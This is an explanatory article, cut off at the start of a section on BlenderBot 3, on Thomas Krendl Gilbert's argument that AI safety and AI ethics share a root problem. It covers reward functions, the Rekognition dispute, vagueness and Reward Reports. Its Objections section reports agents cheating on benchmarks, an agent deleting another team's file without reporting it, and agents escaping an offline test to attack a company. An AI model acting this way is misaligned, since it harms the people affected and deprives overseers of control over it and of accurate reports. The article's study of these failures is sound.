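# Thomas Krendl Gilbert on bringing AI safety and AI ethics together

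## The two research communities and Gilbert's place between them

Thomas Krendl Gilbert is a machine ethicist, a scholar of the moral and political choices people make when they build automated systems. Gilbert has written, usually with co-authors, about a split among researchers who want to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm.

AI safety, in the broad sense, is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. The term also names a narrower community, the people most concerned with advanced systems and with catastrophe, including existential risk, the risk of human extinction or irreparable harm to civilization. AI ethics is research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems, chiefly those already in use. The two communities have different founders and meeting places, and they distrust each other a good deal. Gilbert argues that both are stuck on the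 same underlying problem.

### What each community studies

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that outthink people and escape their control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned that worry into engineering tasks: stopping a system from doing damage on the way to its goal, preventing it from earning its score by a trick, supervising work that people cannot easily check, letting a system experiment without causing accidents, and helping it cope with situations unlike those in its training. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the means available, has heavily influenced the field and treats preventing extinction as a moral priority.

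AI ethics has different origins. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021), which Gilbert co-wrote, traces one technical branch, fair machine learning, to data-mining researchers who worried about bias. The branch grew after the news organization ProPublica reported racial inequalities in software that courts used for pretrial detention decisions. Its researchers write down criteria for fair treatment and adjust models to meet them. Some criteria require a model to treat similar people similarly, and others require equal acceptance or error rates across groups. Certain criteria cannot be met at the same time, so somebody has to make a moral judgement about which bias matters most. Other researchers in AI ethics study privacy, deepfakes, copyright or the energy that large models consume.

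The two communities tend to explain a system's harms differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers suspect that the designers specified the objective badly. Ethics researchers take a sociotechnical view, studying the technology together with the people and institutions around it, and often find that it has copied and enlarged an old inequity.

The two main conferences for ethics researchers, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, are AIES, on AI, ethics and society, and FAccT (earlier FAT*), on fairness, accountability and transparency. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference to itself. Safety researchers hold workshops at the big machine-learning conferences and publish much of their newest work as preprints, on laboratories' websites or on blogs such as LessWrong. To assemble a collection of safety papers,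 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to go through the output of 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers by hand. As a result of these habits, the two groups presumably have few occasions to referee each other's work.

### What each side says against the other

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently taken leave to work on safety at OpenAI, said in a talk that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

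Roytburg and Miller reduce the hostility to one main complaint on each side. Ethics researchers argue that work on improbable future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from the people, often from marginalized groups, whom existing systems already harm (the "Distraction Argument"). Engineers reply that they often can't learn from the ethics literature what a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" requires them to change in a model (the "Scoping Argument").

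*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects a longer list of the two communities' grievances. Critics of AI safety accuse its researchers of putting probabilities on disaster without evidence and of coming from a narrow set of elite universities. They add that talk of extinction flatters AI companies by making their products sound powerful. Safety advocates answer that their critics dismiss uncontrollable AI with words like "fearmongering" instead of arguments, and that working on bias alone may amount to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues regard the two-camp picture as a caricature because plenty of people hold combinations of views that fit neither camp. They also object to the labels, since concern for future generations is an ethical position too, and discrimination by police software is a safety issue for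 the people it affects.

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) attributes the tension mainly to competition, real or perceived, for attention and resources. Häggström is a mathematician who leans towards AI safety and says so at the outset. The competition intensified in the spring of 2023, after two open letters about existential risk drew wide coverage and *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Häggström had expected to find each side accusing the other of taking up all the attention, but found that the calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers.

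Häggström bases that finding on his own reading and conversations, not on a count. Bristow and colleagues record hostility in the opposite direction, which his finding does not cover. Safety advocates have dismissed ethicists' concerns as "pet issues", and companies have penalized some of the people who raised them.

Häggström points out that attention to safety may or may not take attention away from ethics. If the public has a fixed amount of interest in the dangers of AI, more attention to one field means less for the other. But news about extinction might also make people more interested in the whole subject. Suppose ethics gets 60 out of 100 newspaper articles on the effects of AI. If a wave of safety stories doubles the total and cuts the share for ethics to 40 percent, ethics ends up with 80 articles instead of 60.

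Häggström cites two early studies from 2023. Erich Grunewald tracked several measures of attention and resources after the open letters and found that AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of the year, although the release of GPT-4 that spring could explain much of the rise. In an experiment by D. Friedrich, people who had first read about safety concerns gave more support to tackling the problems that ethicists study. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that the Distraction Argument is wrong, at least in its confident form.

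Even with all the money they wanted, the two fields would still disagree on a deeper question, whether existential risk from AI is real. If it is not, any money spent on this kind of safety research is wasted. Häggström's argument that the risk is real has three premises: people can build a machine far better than humans at the skills needed to seize control, they may do so fairly soon, and unless they take great care, the machine's goals may not include human welfare. Häggström supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude local search, which engineers should be able to beat. The third premise draws on two ideas from the safety literature: almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Häggström grants that none of this is a proof,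 but holds that the argument is strong enough that ignoring it would be foolish.

Häggström suggests psychological reasons why many ethicists dismiss the danger. Speakers who open every talk with a joke about the *Terminator* films may come to believe the joke. People used to seeing harm fall on marginalized groups may have trouble with a harm that would fall on everyone. And safety advocates have made the danger sound remote by appealing to the interests of people millions of years from now. This is the weakest part of the essay, as Häggström half admits by calling it speculative. Explaining opponents' views by their psychology makes sense only if their arguments are as thin as Häggström believes, and the example the essay presents as typical is a single panel debate.

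Häggström's remedy is for the two communities to ally against a third camp, the accelerationists, who fear that caution and regulation will hold AI back. Not everyone divides the camps this way. In a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together against two advocates of AI safety. The critic Émile Torres groups safety researchers and accelerationists together because both have roots in the same futurist movements.

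Gilbert says that the two communities share a problem, which is a stronger claim than saying they share an enemy, since people who agree on little else can ally against an enemy. But his proposal has to address a difference that Bristow and colleagues place near the root of the dispute, which is how likely each side thinks AI is to escape human control. Two researchers could agree on how to design every current system and still disagree about that likelihood.

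### Rewards and values

Much of Gilbert's work concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that scores the system's behaviour, so it defines what the system learns to pursue. For example, a robot that cleans a block of flats might earn one point for every gram of dust it picks up. It may learn to empty its bag onto the floor and vacuum the same dust again, because this earns more points than moving to another room. It may also spend all day in the dustiest flats near its charger and never visit the top floor, because its score depends only on how much dust it picks up.

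Value alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what the people it serves or affects value. For a system like the robot, the values in the reward function should match those of designers, users and others whom the system affects, as Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) describe it in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. An engineer can probably fix the trick with the bag by rewarding each gram only once. The top floor is a different sort of problem, because someone has to decide how much cleaning the tenants there deserve if reaching them leaves less time for everybody else. That can't be determined from the robot's dust sensor, and the landlord and the tenants may well disagree about it. A safety researcher would recognize the trick with the bag and an ethics researcher would recognize the neglect of the tenants, but the same scoring rule causes both.

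### Gilbert's path to the question

New America's short biography, *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*, records that Gilbert designed an interdisciplinary doctorate in machine ethics and epistemology at Berkeley. During those years Gilbert also worked at the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety laboratory. Gilbert's interests there drew heavily on democratic theory. Another profile from the period, the Federation of American Scientists' *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*, mentions "the significance of popular sovereignty for resolving ambiguities in norms", which means that when it is unclear exactly what a rule requires, the public should help settle it. The same profile applies the idea to automated vehicles, which should be fair to different groups, safe among a city's institutions and accountable to the public, a list that covers the concerns of both communities.

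Gilbert's dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, asks how people could use AI tools to reorganize their choices about how to live together, rather than the usual question of how AI can better predict or protect the decisions people already make. Gilbert argues against both the belief that a machine can learn the structure of human activities just by watching and the belief that AI can have no part in modelling or developing them. CHAI (2021) announced that Gilbert was graduating and would join the Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech in New York as a postdoctoral researcher, to expand a community that studies the political economy of reinforcement learning.

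Political economy had already appeared in an earlier paper, "The Passions and the Reward Functions: Rival Views of AI Safety?", which Gilbert submitted to the 2020 FAT* conference. The only public trace of the paper appears to be a three-sentence CHAI notice from August 28, 2019, *Thomas Gilbert Submits “The Passions and the Reward Functions”*. According to CHAI, the paper compared approaches to AI safety with schools of classical political economy and sorted the approaches into four camps. It drew on old disputes about how free markets relate to human preferences and to political sovereignty to set out the camps' main claims and disagreements and what each could learn from the others. CHAI did not name the four camps, match them with particular economists or report whether the conference accepted the paper.

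Even CHAI's short notice shows how broadly Gilbert was using the word "safety". It gives three examples of the approaches in the paper: CHAI's own; that of the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society groups together; and value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology. Only CHAI's approach belongs to AI safety in the community's narrow sense. Gilbert submitted this comparison of views on safety to the main AI ethics conference.

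Two joint papers from 2021 compare AI safety, fair machine learning and a third field that studies robots and other machines working around people. Andrus and colleagues argue that each field grew up around a particular fear, which was extinction for AI safety, inequality for fair machine learning and accidents for the third field. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, advise readers not to take the fields' names too seriously, since researchers in all three agree that a good system must be both safe and fair. The researchers disagree about what those words mean in practice. Safety researchers want a system that can learn any human preference from behaviour, which spares the designer from deciding which values are at stake. Fairness researchers start from criteria that human institutions already use and try to translate them into algorithms.

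Andrus and colleagues object that in both cases researchers act as if society had given them a well-defined problem. A method for fair lending may then be applied to pretrial detention, although banks and criminal courts have little in common. They call the supposed gap between social problem and technical tool "normatively indeterminate", meaning that there is no agreed standard for how a system should behave, not that researchers are unaware of one. They base their argument on a reading of the fields' histories, not a survey of researchers. They do not find the fields equally at fault, and they credit fairness researchers with engaging more actively with outside critics.

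Gilbert's thesis, as it emerges from the joint papers, is that researchers in both communities try to build values into systems before anyone has settled what those systems are for and whom they should serve. Better mathematics or more data cannot settle these questions without an agreed standard, and none exists. People have to decide together, and those a system affects need a way to contest the decision.

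## The dispute over Amazon's facial recognition and the argument for a common root

Dobbe and colleagues first argued in 2019 that no agreed standard exists, using a dispute between Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization, as an example. In June 2021 they reworked the argument into a longer, more philosophical paper with the same title, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*.

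### The test and Amazon's reply

Amazon's cloud business sells Rekognition, a service that finds and compares faces in images. In a 2018 test that cost $12.33, the ACLU used it to compare 25,000 public arrest photos with photos of all 535 members of Congress. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reports that the software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 percent of Congress by the ACLU's count. That is roughly one false match for every ten members of colour and one for every 25 other members. The numbers are small (about 11 members of colour were falsely matched), but earlier research had also found face recognition less accurate for people with darker skin.

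Dobbe and colleagues write that the ACLU trained Rekognition on the arrest photos. According to Snow, the ACLU only searched the photos, using the product anyone could buy and Amazon's default settings.

In its defence, Amazon objected to those settings. The software scores how closely two photos match, out of 100, and discards results below a confidence threshold that the user can set. The default was 80 percent. Matt Wood, Amazon's general manager for deep learning and AI, replied that 80 percent was the wrong setting for public safety work and that Amazon recommended 99 percent, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). An Amazon spokesperson gave a lower figure for police, at least 95 percent, in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018).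 Amazon also reran the test on a larger set of photos and reported that misidentifications fell to zero.

That answer depends on the police using the recommended setting. The only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, set no threshold, according to Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined*. Amazon said this was not irresponsible use. The sheriff's office had reasons for setting no threshold. It treated the results as leads, and its policy barred investigators from acting on a lead alone. One of its slides also shows a correct match with a score of 96.03 percent, which a 99 percent threshold would have hidden.

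Raising the threshold can remove true matches along with false ones. An engineer can measure how many of each a police department gets at 80, 95 or 99 percent, but testing the software cannot settle how many innocent people the police may question to catch one more burglar. Wood came close to conceding this when he said it was reasonable for the government to specify the confidence levels that police must meet.

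### What "safe" could mean

Dobbe and colleagues divide safety into protection from harm, robustness in adverse conditions and resiliency under stress. They argue that all three terms are vague in the Rekognition case.

Amazon and the ACLU disagreed over who deserves protection. Amazon's team had settled the system's design through agreements with the customers who intended to use it, and the system worked as agreed. The ACLU was thinking of the people whose faces the police would search, who had not agreed to anything. For them, correcting an error after the police have acted on it is too late. Amazon relied on private contracts and the ACLU on public guarantees, so each could be right by its own definition of protection. Dobbe and colleagues think the dispute could be resolved either by giving one definition absolute priority or by holding the whole development process to a consistent external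 standard.

Robustness raises the issue of who has to adapt. Engineers could refine the tool until cities can rely on it, or officials could reform their institutions to prepare cities for it. The choice also determines who takes the blame for a failure. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that an apology and a promise of better accuracy would have settled the dispute. The self-driving car company Waymo regularly publishes safety reports, but Phoenix residents complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in its "beta test". By 2019 a few American cities had banned their own agencies from using facial recognition.

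To judge a system's resiliency, people need some idea of its normal state so they can tell when something has gone wrong. The scholar Luke Stark doubts that facial recognition has an acceptable one. He argues that ranking faces on a large scale creates categories that push any authority towards discrimination, so governments should regulate the tools until hardly anyone uses them. Michal Kosinski, by contrast, defended a study claiming that a neural network could detect sexual orientation from photos, arguing that such work helps people understand human behaviour. Dobbe and colleagues admit that Amazon and the ACLU never argued at this level, so resiliency explains less of their dispute than protection does.

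A perfectly accurate Rekognition would eliminate false matches and the racial gap in them. That would be a real gain, but several of Snow's objections would still apply. Snow warns that people could lose their freedom because of an identification, "whether accurate or not", and that face surveillance could frighten people away from protests or worship. Better accuracy would make the second problem worse, because police who wanted a list of everyone at a march would get a complete one. Snow called for a moratorium on police use, not a higher threshold. Dobbe and colleagues present the ACLU's complaint as mainly about accuracy and bias, which makes their own case look weaker than it is.

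### From vagueness to a common root

Dobbe and colleagues' 2021 argument starts from the premise that every AI system needs a shared definition of what would make it safe. They find no such definition and attribute this to vagueness, the lack of a clear boundary for a concept. The usual illustration is a heap of sand. Removing one grain still leaves a heap, but repeated removals eventually leave a single grain, which is not a heap, even though no one removal seems to have made the difference. The same problem applies to "safe". If a threshold of 99 percent is safe for police work, then 98.9 percent presumably is too, and so on down to settings that nobody would accept.

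Engineers commonly treat a gap like this as normative uncertainty. They assume that a right standard exists and that the machine can get closer to it with more data. Dobbe and colleagues argue that the gap is often normative indeterminacy, meaning that there is no standard for the machine to learn. Their main support comes from systems engineering, where researchers have found that safety arises from how a machine interacts with its operators, procedures and institutions. A new system changes those interactions, so people's past behaviour cannot contain a complete standard for it.

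Developers still have to decide what information the system uses, what it aims for and where it operates, and each decision favours some people over others. If they treat these decisions purely as measurement, they make political choices without admitting it. According to Dobbe and colleagues, each existing approach to safe AI follows one classical theory of vagueness, usually unreflectively, and so deals with only part of the problem.

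Epistemicists hold that some exact number of grains makes a heap, even if nobody will ever know it. Applied to values, this view implies that any two options have a true ranking, in which one is better or they are equal. Expected utility theory, the standard mathematics of rational choice, makes a similar assumption called completeness, which requires the chooser to regard A as at least as good as B, or B as at least as good as A, for any options A and B.

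Dobbe and colleagues place value alignment here. Their main example is Stuart Russell's design for a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machine starts out unsure what those preferences are and learns them from human behaviour. They also cite Mark Zuckerberg, who was willing to bet that a "fundamental mathematical law" governs whom and what people care about. This kind of feedback, preference learning, fails where there is little behaviour to observe, or where people have good reasons not to be watched. For instance, someone who walks past a police camera has made no choice that Rekognition could learn from.

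Ontic incomparabilists believe that some values cannot be ranked. They think even someone who knew everything about the universe could not say at which grain a heap of sand stops being a heap, because no such fact exists. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with critical scholars who hold that any formal scheme of values excludes some people. These scholars include Stark, who has compared facial recognition to plutonium, and Mireille Hildebrandt, who wants designers to treat the human self as something that cannot be computed. These critics favour refusal, the outright rejection of a system, as a form of feedback. The ACLU's call for a moratorium seems to be an example. Dobbe and colleagues leave open whether refusal can produce a more just society without other kinds of feedback.

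**Semantic indeterminism.** Semantic indeterminists hold that a community decides what counts as a heap, so Persians and Romans could draw the line in different places without either being wrong. Dobbe and colleagues see this attitude in FAccT research, which has many definitions of fairness. Companies build tools on these definitions to check for equitable outcomes across groups, and standards bodies try to turn them into certificates. But "fairness" means different things inside and outside a machine-learning laboratory. To reconcile the meanings, developers would have to learn what people want and let them say no, which brings back preference learning and refusal. Dobbe and colleagues think the fairness approach only postpones the difficulty.

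Two of the three responses belong to AI ethics, so the theory divides that community internally as well as separating it from AI safety. Researchers who want to repair facial recognition and those who want to ban it disagree about something fundamental, although both work on present harms.

In 2019 Dobbe and colleagues had put software engineers and technology enthusiasts under semantic indeterminacy, illustrated with the same Zuckerberg quotation. In 2021 they moved the quotation to epistemicism, where it fits much better, and put fairness research under semantic indeterminism. The change suggests that the labels are their interpretation and not a finding about what researchers believe. An engineer may well use preference learning because it works, with no opinion on whether moral truths have precise boundaries.

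The practical conclusion doesn't depend much on the labels, or even on indeterminacy in the strict sense, so an epistemicist could accept it. Even if there is a right threshold for police searches and nobody can find it, the county still has to pick a number, and the people whose faces it searches still have an interest in which one.

### Parity

Dobbe and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Ruth Chang to describe how people can choose without a common measure. Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, a relation she calls parity.

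Suppose a town council is choosing between face-recognition cameras, which would help solve more burglaries, and extra street patrols, which wouldn't scan anyone's face. After long discussion, the council finds neither plan better. If the plans were exactly equal, a ten-dollar discount on the cameras should settle the matter, but it wouldn't. The plans can still be compared, since both are better than spending the money on nothing. Chang, as quoted by Dobbe and colleagues, describes such options as "in the same neighborhood of value" but very different in kind.

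Chang uses the term "hard choice" for a choice between options that are on a par. More information will not settle such a choice, but the chooser can settle it by committing to one option, which creates a new reason for that option.

In the 2019 version, Dobbe and colleagues offer parity as a way of looking at the problem and do not claim that it is philosophically superior to other positions. Parity lets designers compare options, as value alignment requires, without assuming the single scale that critical scholars reject. Dobbe and colleagues write in an appendix that a complete account will need to "combine the intuitions of technical AI Safety and critical perspectives". This is probably the plainest statement in either version of the aim to bring the two together.

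To argue that the time was right, Dobbe and colleagues cite researchers on both sides who had acknowledged the limits of formal methods. Among those concerned with existential risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield wrote that designers would inevitably misspecify reward functions and would need help from outside social institutions. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wanted to recruit social scientists to study how human psychology affects what people tell a machine. In the fairness literature, Andrew Selbst and colleagues described the traps in turning fairness into mathematics, and Alexandra Chouldechova demonstrated the trade-offs between fairness criteria.

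Four papers are a small sample, and the safety researchers who wrote two of them concede less than they seem to. They accept that engineers cannot write down everything people want, but not that there may be no complete answer to find. Dobbe and colleagues recognize this in their appendix, where they complain that both proposals still involve learning the missing norms and putting them into a reward function. By 2019, then, the two communities agreed that formal methods fall short but disagreed about the reason, and the theory of a common root depends on that reason.

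### Objections

The theory has little to offer on the communities' factual disagreement about catastrophe. Dobbe and colleagues place existential risk at one end of a continuum of approaches that define the "uncertain scale" of possible harm, but they do not ask how likely the extreme outcome is, or what should happen when researchers disagree about it. "Extinct" is a much clearer word than "safe" or "fair". If one person puts the probability of extinction at one in ten and another at one in a million, more evidence could in principle bring them together, so this is ordinary uncertainty. Values matter afterwards, when people must decide how much to give up now to avoid a disaster of a given probability, but someone who thinks the probability is practically zero has hardly anything to weigh.

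Another objection, which neither version addresses, is that a system can defy a goal that everyone agreed on. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It contains results for 20 models working as agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Gray Swan tested them in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The margins of error are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8), so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large for the margins to explain.

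In one of Faisal's examples, an agent was assigned to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The teams could tell this was wrong without deliberating about their values. In a more alarming case in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their offline environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Safety researchers worry most about failures of this sort, and even perfect agreement about whom a system should serve would not prevent them.

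Dobbe and colleagues partly answer this objection by telling developers to verify that a system meets its specification and by calling technical work necessary but not sufficient. Their position allows for research on cheating, but it also means that some AI safety work deals with a problem that vagueness did not cause.

The objection holds because many cases of cheating are clear. A defender could point out that the definition is unclear at the margins too, since Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary that an agent should not cross, and somebody has to decide where that boundary lies. But AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, classifies behaviour as cheating only if a model leaves the scope set for it or does something the rules explicitly prohibit, and its staff still found examples in tests where nobody had specifically prompted a model to cheat. The defender can fairly say that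 measuring a cheating rate doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. An error in 0.8 percent of runs may be tolerable in an agent that sorts photographs and intolerable in one that manages hospital records. Patients may also disagree with the hospital about what is acceptable.

The last difficulty is that Chang developed parity for a single chooser. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge this and reinterpret the idea for groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes hard choices political. This changes the idea more than they recognize. A single chooser who finds two options on a par can commit to one of them. Amazon and the ACLU did not find their options on a par, since each thought its own was better, and they had no common will to put behind either. If Amazon commits itself to selling Rekognition to the police, that gives a protester no reason to accept being scanned.

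So something other than parity has to determine whose commitment counts. For this, Dobbe and colleagues draw on Elizabeth Anderson's theory of democracy, in which dissent alerts a majority that its policy may need changing, and they want developers to provide channels for dissent. Where dissent persists and no consensus emerges, they would keep open the option of not building the system. In the case of Rekognition, that option would favor the ACLU, giving it what it wanted and Amazon nothing.

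## Shared methods for systems that learn from rewards

Dobbe and colleagues propose that developers make a long series of decisions together with the people whom the system will affect, with refusing to build it as a last resort. Gilbert and other co-authors designed a document in which developers would record such decisions and revise them. Neither method is specific to AI safety or AI ethics, so a researcher worried about catastrophe would fill in the same document as one worried about discrimination.

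### One company's cars in a whole city

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) considers a fleet of self-driving cars that grows until it covers an entire city. The fleet's designers have to decide how far ahead the cars plan, what earns them reward and what information they use. Gilbert had used self-driving cars as a case before, in a white paper that the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence reported in *Tom Gilbert Publishes Simons Institute White Paper* (2021).

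Reinforcement learning systems usually give later rewards less weight. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward a second later and so on, the car learns to maximize

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With γ at 0.9, a reward one minute away counts for about 0.2 percent of its full value, so the car practically ignores a traffic jam that far ahead. With γ at 0.99, the same reward counts for 55 percent.

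No planning horizon is right in general. A car that plans only a moment ahead may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, which wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively. A car that plans too far ahead may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a crowded junction miles away, which can provoke road rage and cause accidents. It is also unfair, because the company saves fuel by delaying the people behind its cars.

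The choice of reward has similar effects. Good driving could mean avoiding collisions, saving fuel or getting passengers there quickly, and each definition could send the cars down different streets. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) mentions a precedent in Los Gatos, California, where routing software helped to clog suburban roads by recommending a shortcut that could not take the traffic. A fleet rewarded for short journeys could do the same, and wear potholes into the most efficient roads. Children on those streets would face more cars, and residents would live with the damage.

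Designers also decide which signals the cars respond to. At a four-way stop, a fleet might respond only to its distance from other vehicles, and not to a pedestrian's gaze, a driver's wave or a horn. Such a fleet is much easier to train and may do no harm on a motorway. But pedestrians and cyclists in a city centre rely on those signals to get across, so the city may have to adapt its streets to the cars' sensors. Andrew Ng, then on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, suggested that the industry should "partner with the government to ask people to be lawful and considerate". Something similar happened when cars first arrived and walking across the road came to be treated as jaywalking.

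Residents can adjust to a few self-driving taxis, or complain about them. But Gilbert and colleagues argue that once a single company runs much of the traffic, it has in effect privatized the roads and decides which burdens the public has to bear.

The example supports a modest version of Gilbert's thesis. As with the cleaning robot, safety and fairness depend on the same design decisions, so it makes sense to examine them together, but that doesn't make them the same problem. A city can count collisions, and nearly everyone wants fewer of them, but there is less agreement about which neighbourhood should get the traffic.

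### Four practices and their dilemmas

Dobbe and colleagues divide system development into four practices, each with a dilemma that developers have to revisit as the system changes. The fleet can illustrate all four.

Sociotechnical specification means settling what the system is for, whom it serves and who runs it. Developers have to balance inclusion against resolution. A city that consults passengers, cyclists, bus drivers and the residents of every district will hear more objections, but it still has to produce requirements that an engineer can meet. Dobbe and colleagues would settle in advance any disagreement that would prevent the system from working, and leave the rest for the people affected to take up according to their own concerns.

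Gilbert (2022), in *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, summarizes joint work that sorts these questions into three kinds. For technical questions, engineers only need to implement an answer. For sociotechnical ones, designers must first explain or justify their control over the matter. For social ones, nobody has agreed on the goal. For example, engineers can define measures for a fleet's direct effect on air quality, but mining cobalt for its batteries raises political and legal questions about the supply chain. Even electric cars could increase emissions if they made traffic efficient enough for the same roads to carry twice as many vehicles. They could also change which neighbourhoods people can afford to live in. Gilbert wants designers to plan for such effects, but not to dictate public policy on their own.

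Featurization is the choice of what the system takes into account, and designers can include too little or the wrong things. A fleet that registers only distances has too few features. Cameras that tracked pedestrians' eyes would help predict who is about to step off the kerb, but the company would then be analysing people's faces without their consent, much as in the Rekognition dispute. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to drop features that work technically but do not suit the setting. Developers may also have to choose a simpler model that performs less well so that people can follow how it reaches its decisions.

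Optimization covers the tuning of the system and the tests it has to pass. The dilemma is between verification, which checks the system against its specification, and validation, which checks how it performs in the world. Dobbe and colleagues attach the question "was the right system built" to verification and "was the system built right" to validation, which is confusing because engineers normally use these phrases the other way round.

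The distinction is still useful. A fleet can meet every requirement in a simulated city and fail in a real one because it has learned to exploit details that exist only in the simulation. A team with limited time and money may have to give up a month of supervised driving in the rain to run another million simulated miles.

Integration puts the system into use, and the people it affects may then respond through exit or voice, terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit means leaving, and voice means pressing for changes. A passenger who dislikes the fleet can take the bus, but a pedestrian has no other streets to use. Voice matters more for people who cannot leave, and Dobbe and colleagues want operators to keep channels open for proposals, test those proposals and report back regularly.

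All four practices rely on dissent, which differs from the feedback a learning system normally collects. A passenger's star rating helps the fleet get better at what it already does. People who petition to keep the fleet off a street with a school are objecting to its being there at all, which no number of ratings can express. In Anderson's theory, dissent also makes the majority treat its policy as an experiment that could turn out badly. A dissent channel therefore has to reach someone who can change the system's purpose or cancel the project.

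Dobbe and colleagues do not provide a rule for resolving any of the dilemmas. They describe their framework as conceptual and name qualities that developers should cultivate, such as solidarity and stewardship. If the company wants cameras that track pedestrians' eyes and the residents object, the framework can help identify the dispute and the people who should take part in it, but not who should win. This is consistent with their claim that no agreed standard exists, but it won't satisfy a city official who has to decide soon whether to issue a permit.

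The methods also require different training. Dobbe and colleagues want engineers and data scientists to learn the four practices before they manage advanced systems. Dean and colleagues ask current researchers to examine what their field values, how well a problem on paper matches real conditions, who takes part in reaching agreement and what happens when a design proves inadequate.

Dean and colleagues add that researchers can borrow methods from neighbouring fields, and correction looks like a good place to start. Safety researchers study corrigibility, the ability to step in and change what a system has learned. Fairness researchers study contestability and recourse, which let people challenge a decision and seek a remedy. Corrigibility generally protects the operator's control, while contestability gives a claim to the person affected by the decision. A dissent channel needs both, because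 a successful complaint has no effect unless someone can change the system.

### Reward Reports

A Reward Report is a document, updated over a system's life, that records what the system optimizes, why, and how people monitor it. Other researchers had introduced datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which describe a trained model and its recommended uses. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of model cards would leave out too much, including why the designers chose a learning method and what evidence would change their minds.

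Gilbert and colleagues are mainly concerned with feedback. When a self-driving car brakes because a cyclist swerves, it is reacting under a fixed rule, which is control feedback. When engineers retrain the fleet because it brakes too hard, they change the rule, which is behaviour feedback. If cyclists then abandon the main road because of the cars, the city has changed in response to the system. The researchers call this exogenous feedback and consider it unavoidable in practice, because designers cannot foresee everything a system will do to its surroundings. A report completed before launch would therefore soon be out of date.

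The form has six sections, which a fleet operator might have to answer along these lines:

| Section | Main fields | Questions for a self-driving fleet |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Owner, dates, contact, other resources | Who runs the fleet, and whom can a resident call? |
| Optimization intent | Goal, performance metrics, oversight metrics, known failure modes | Why reward short journeys? Which districts wait longest for a car? |
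| Institutional interface | Agencies, stakeholders, explainability, recourse | Which jobs does the fleet take over from the city's traffic department? |
| Implementation | Reward, environment, measurement, algorithm, data flow, limitations, engineering tricks | How far ahead do the cars plan? Do they register a pedestrian's wave? |
| Evaluation | Test environment, offline results, validity, performance standards | How closely did the simulated city match the real one? |
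| System maintenance | Reporting cadence, update triggers, changelog | How many near misses would force a review? |

The section on optimization intent brings the two communities closest together. Under "known failure modes", designers describe earlier cases of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and explain how they have avoided it. Under "oversight metrics", they list what they monitor but do not reward, such as differences in performance between demographic groups, and explain why they left these measures out of the reward.

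The designer or the organization that deploys the system is responsible for the report, which also names whoever completed it. They set a schedule for revisiting it and list events that would force an earlier review, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or a group of stakeholders with the power to demand an audit doing so. The changelog records each revision and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues regard it as the main difference from other kinds of documentation. In the white paper, they also want designers to describe rejected alternatives, so that a regulator or court can see what else was possible.

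### The report on BlenderBot 3

The main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve through conversations with users. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Gilbert and colleagues compiled their report on it from Meta's published material, with help from the chatbot's designers.

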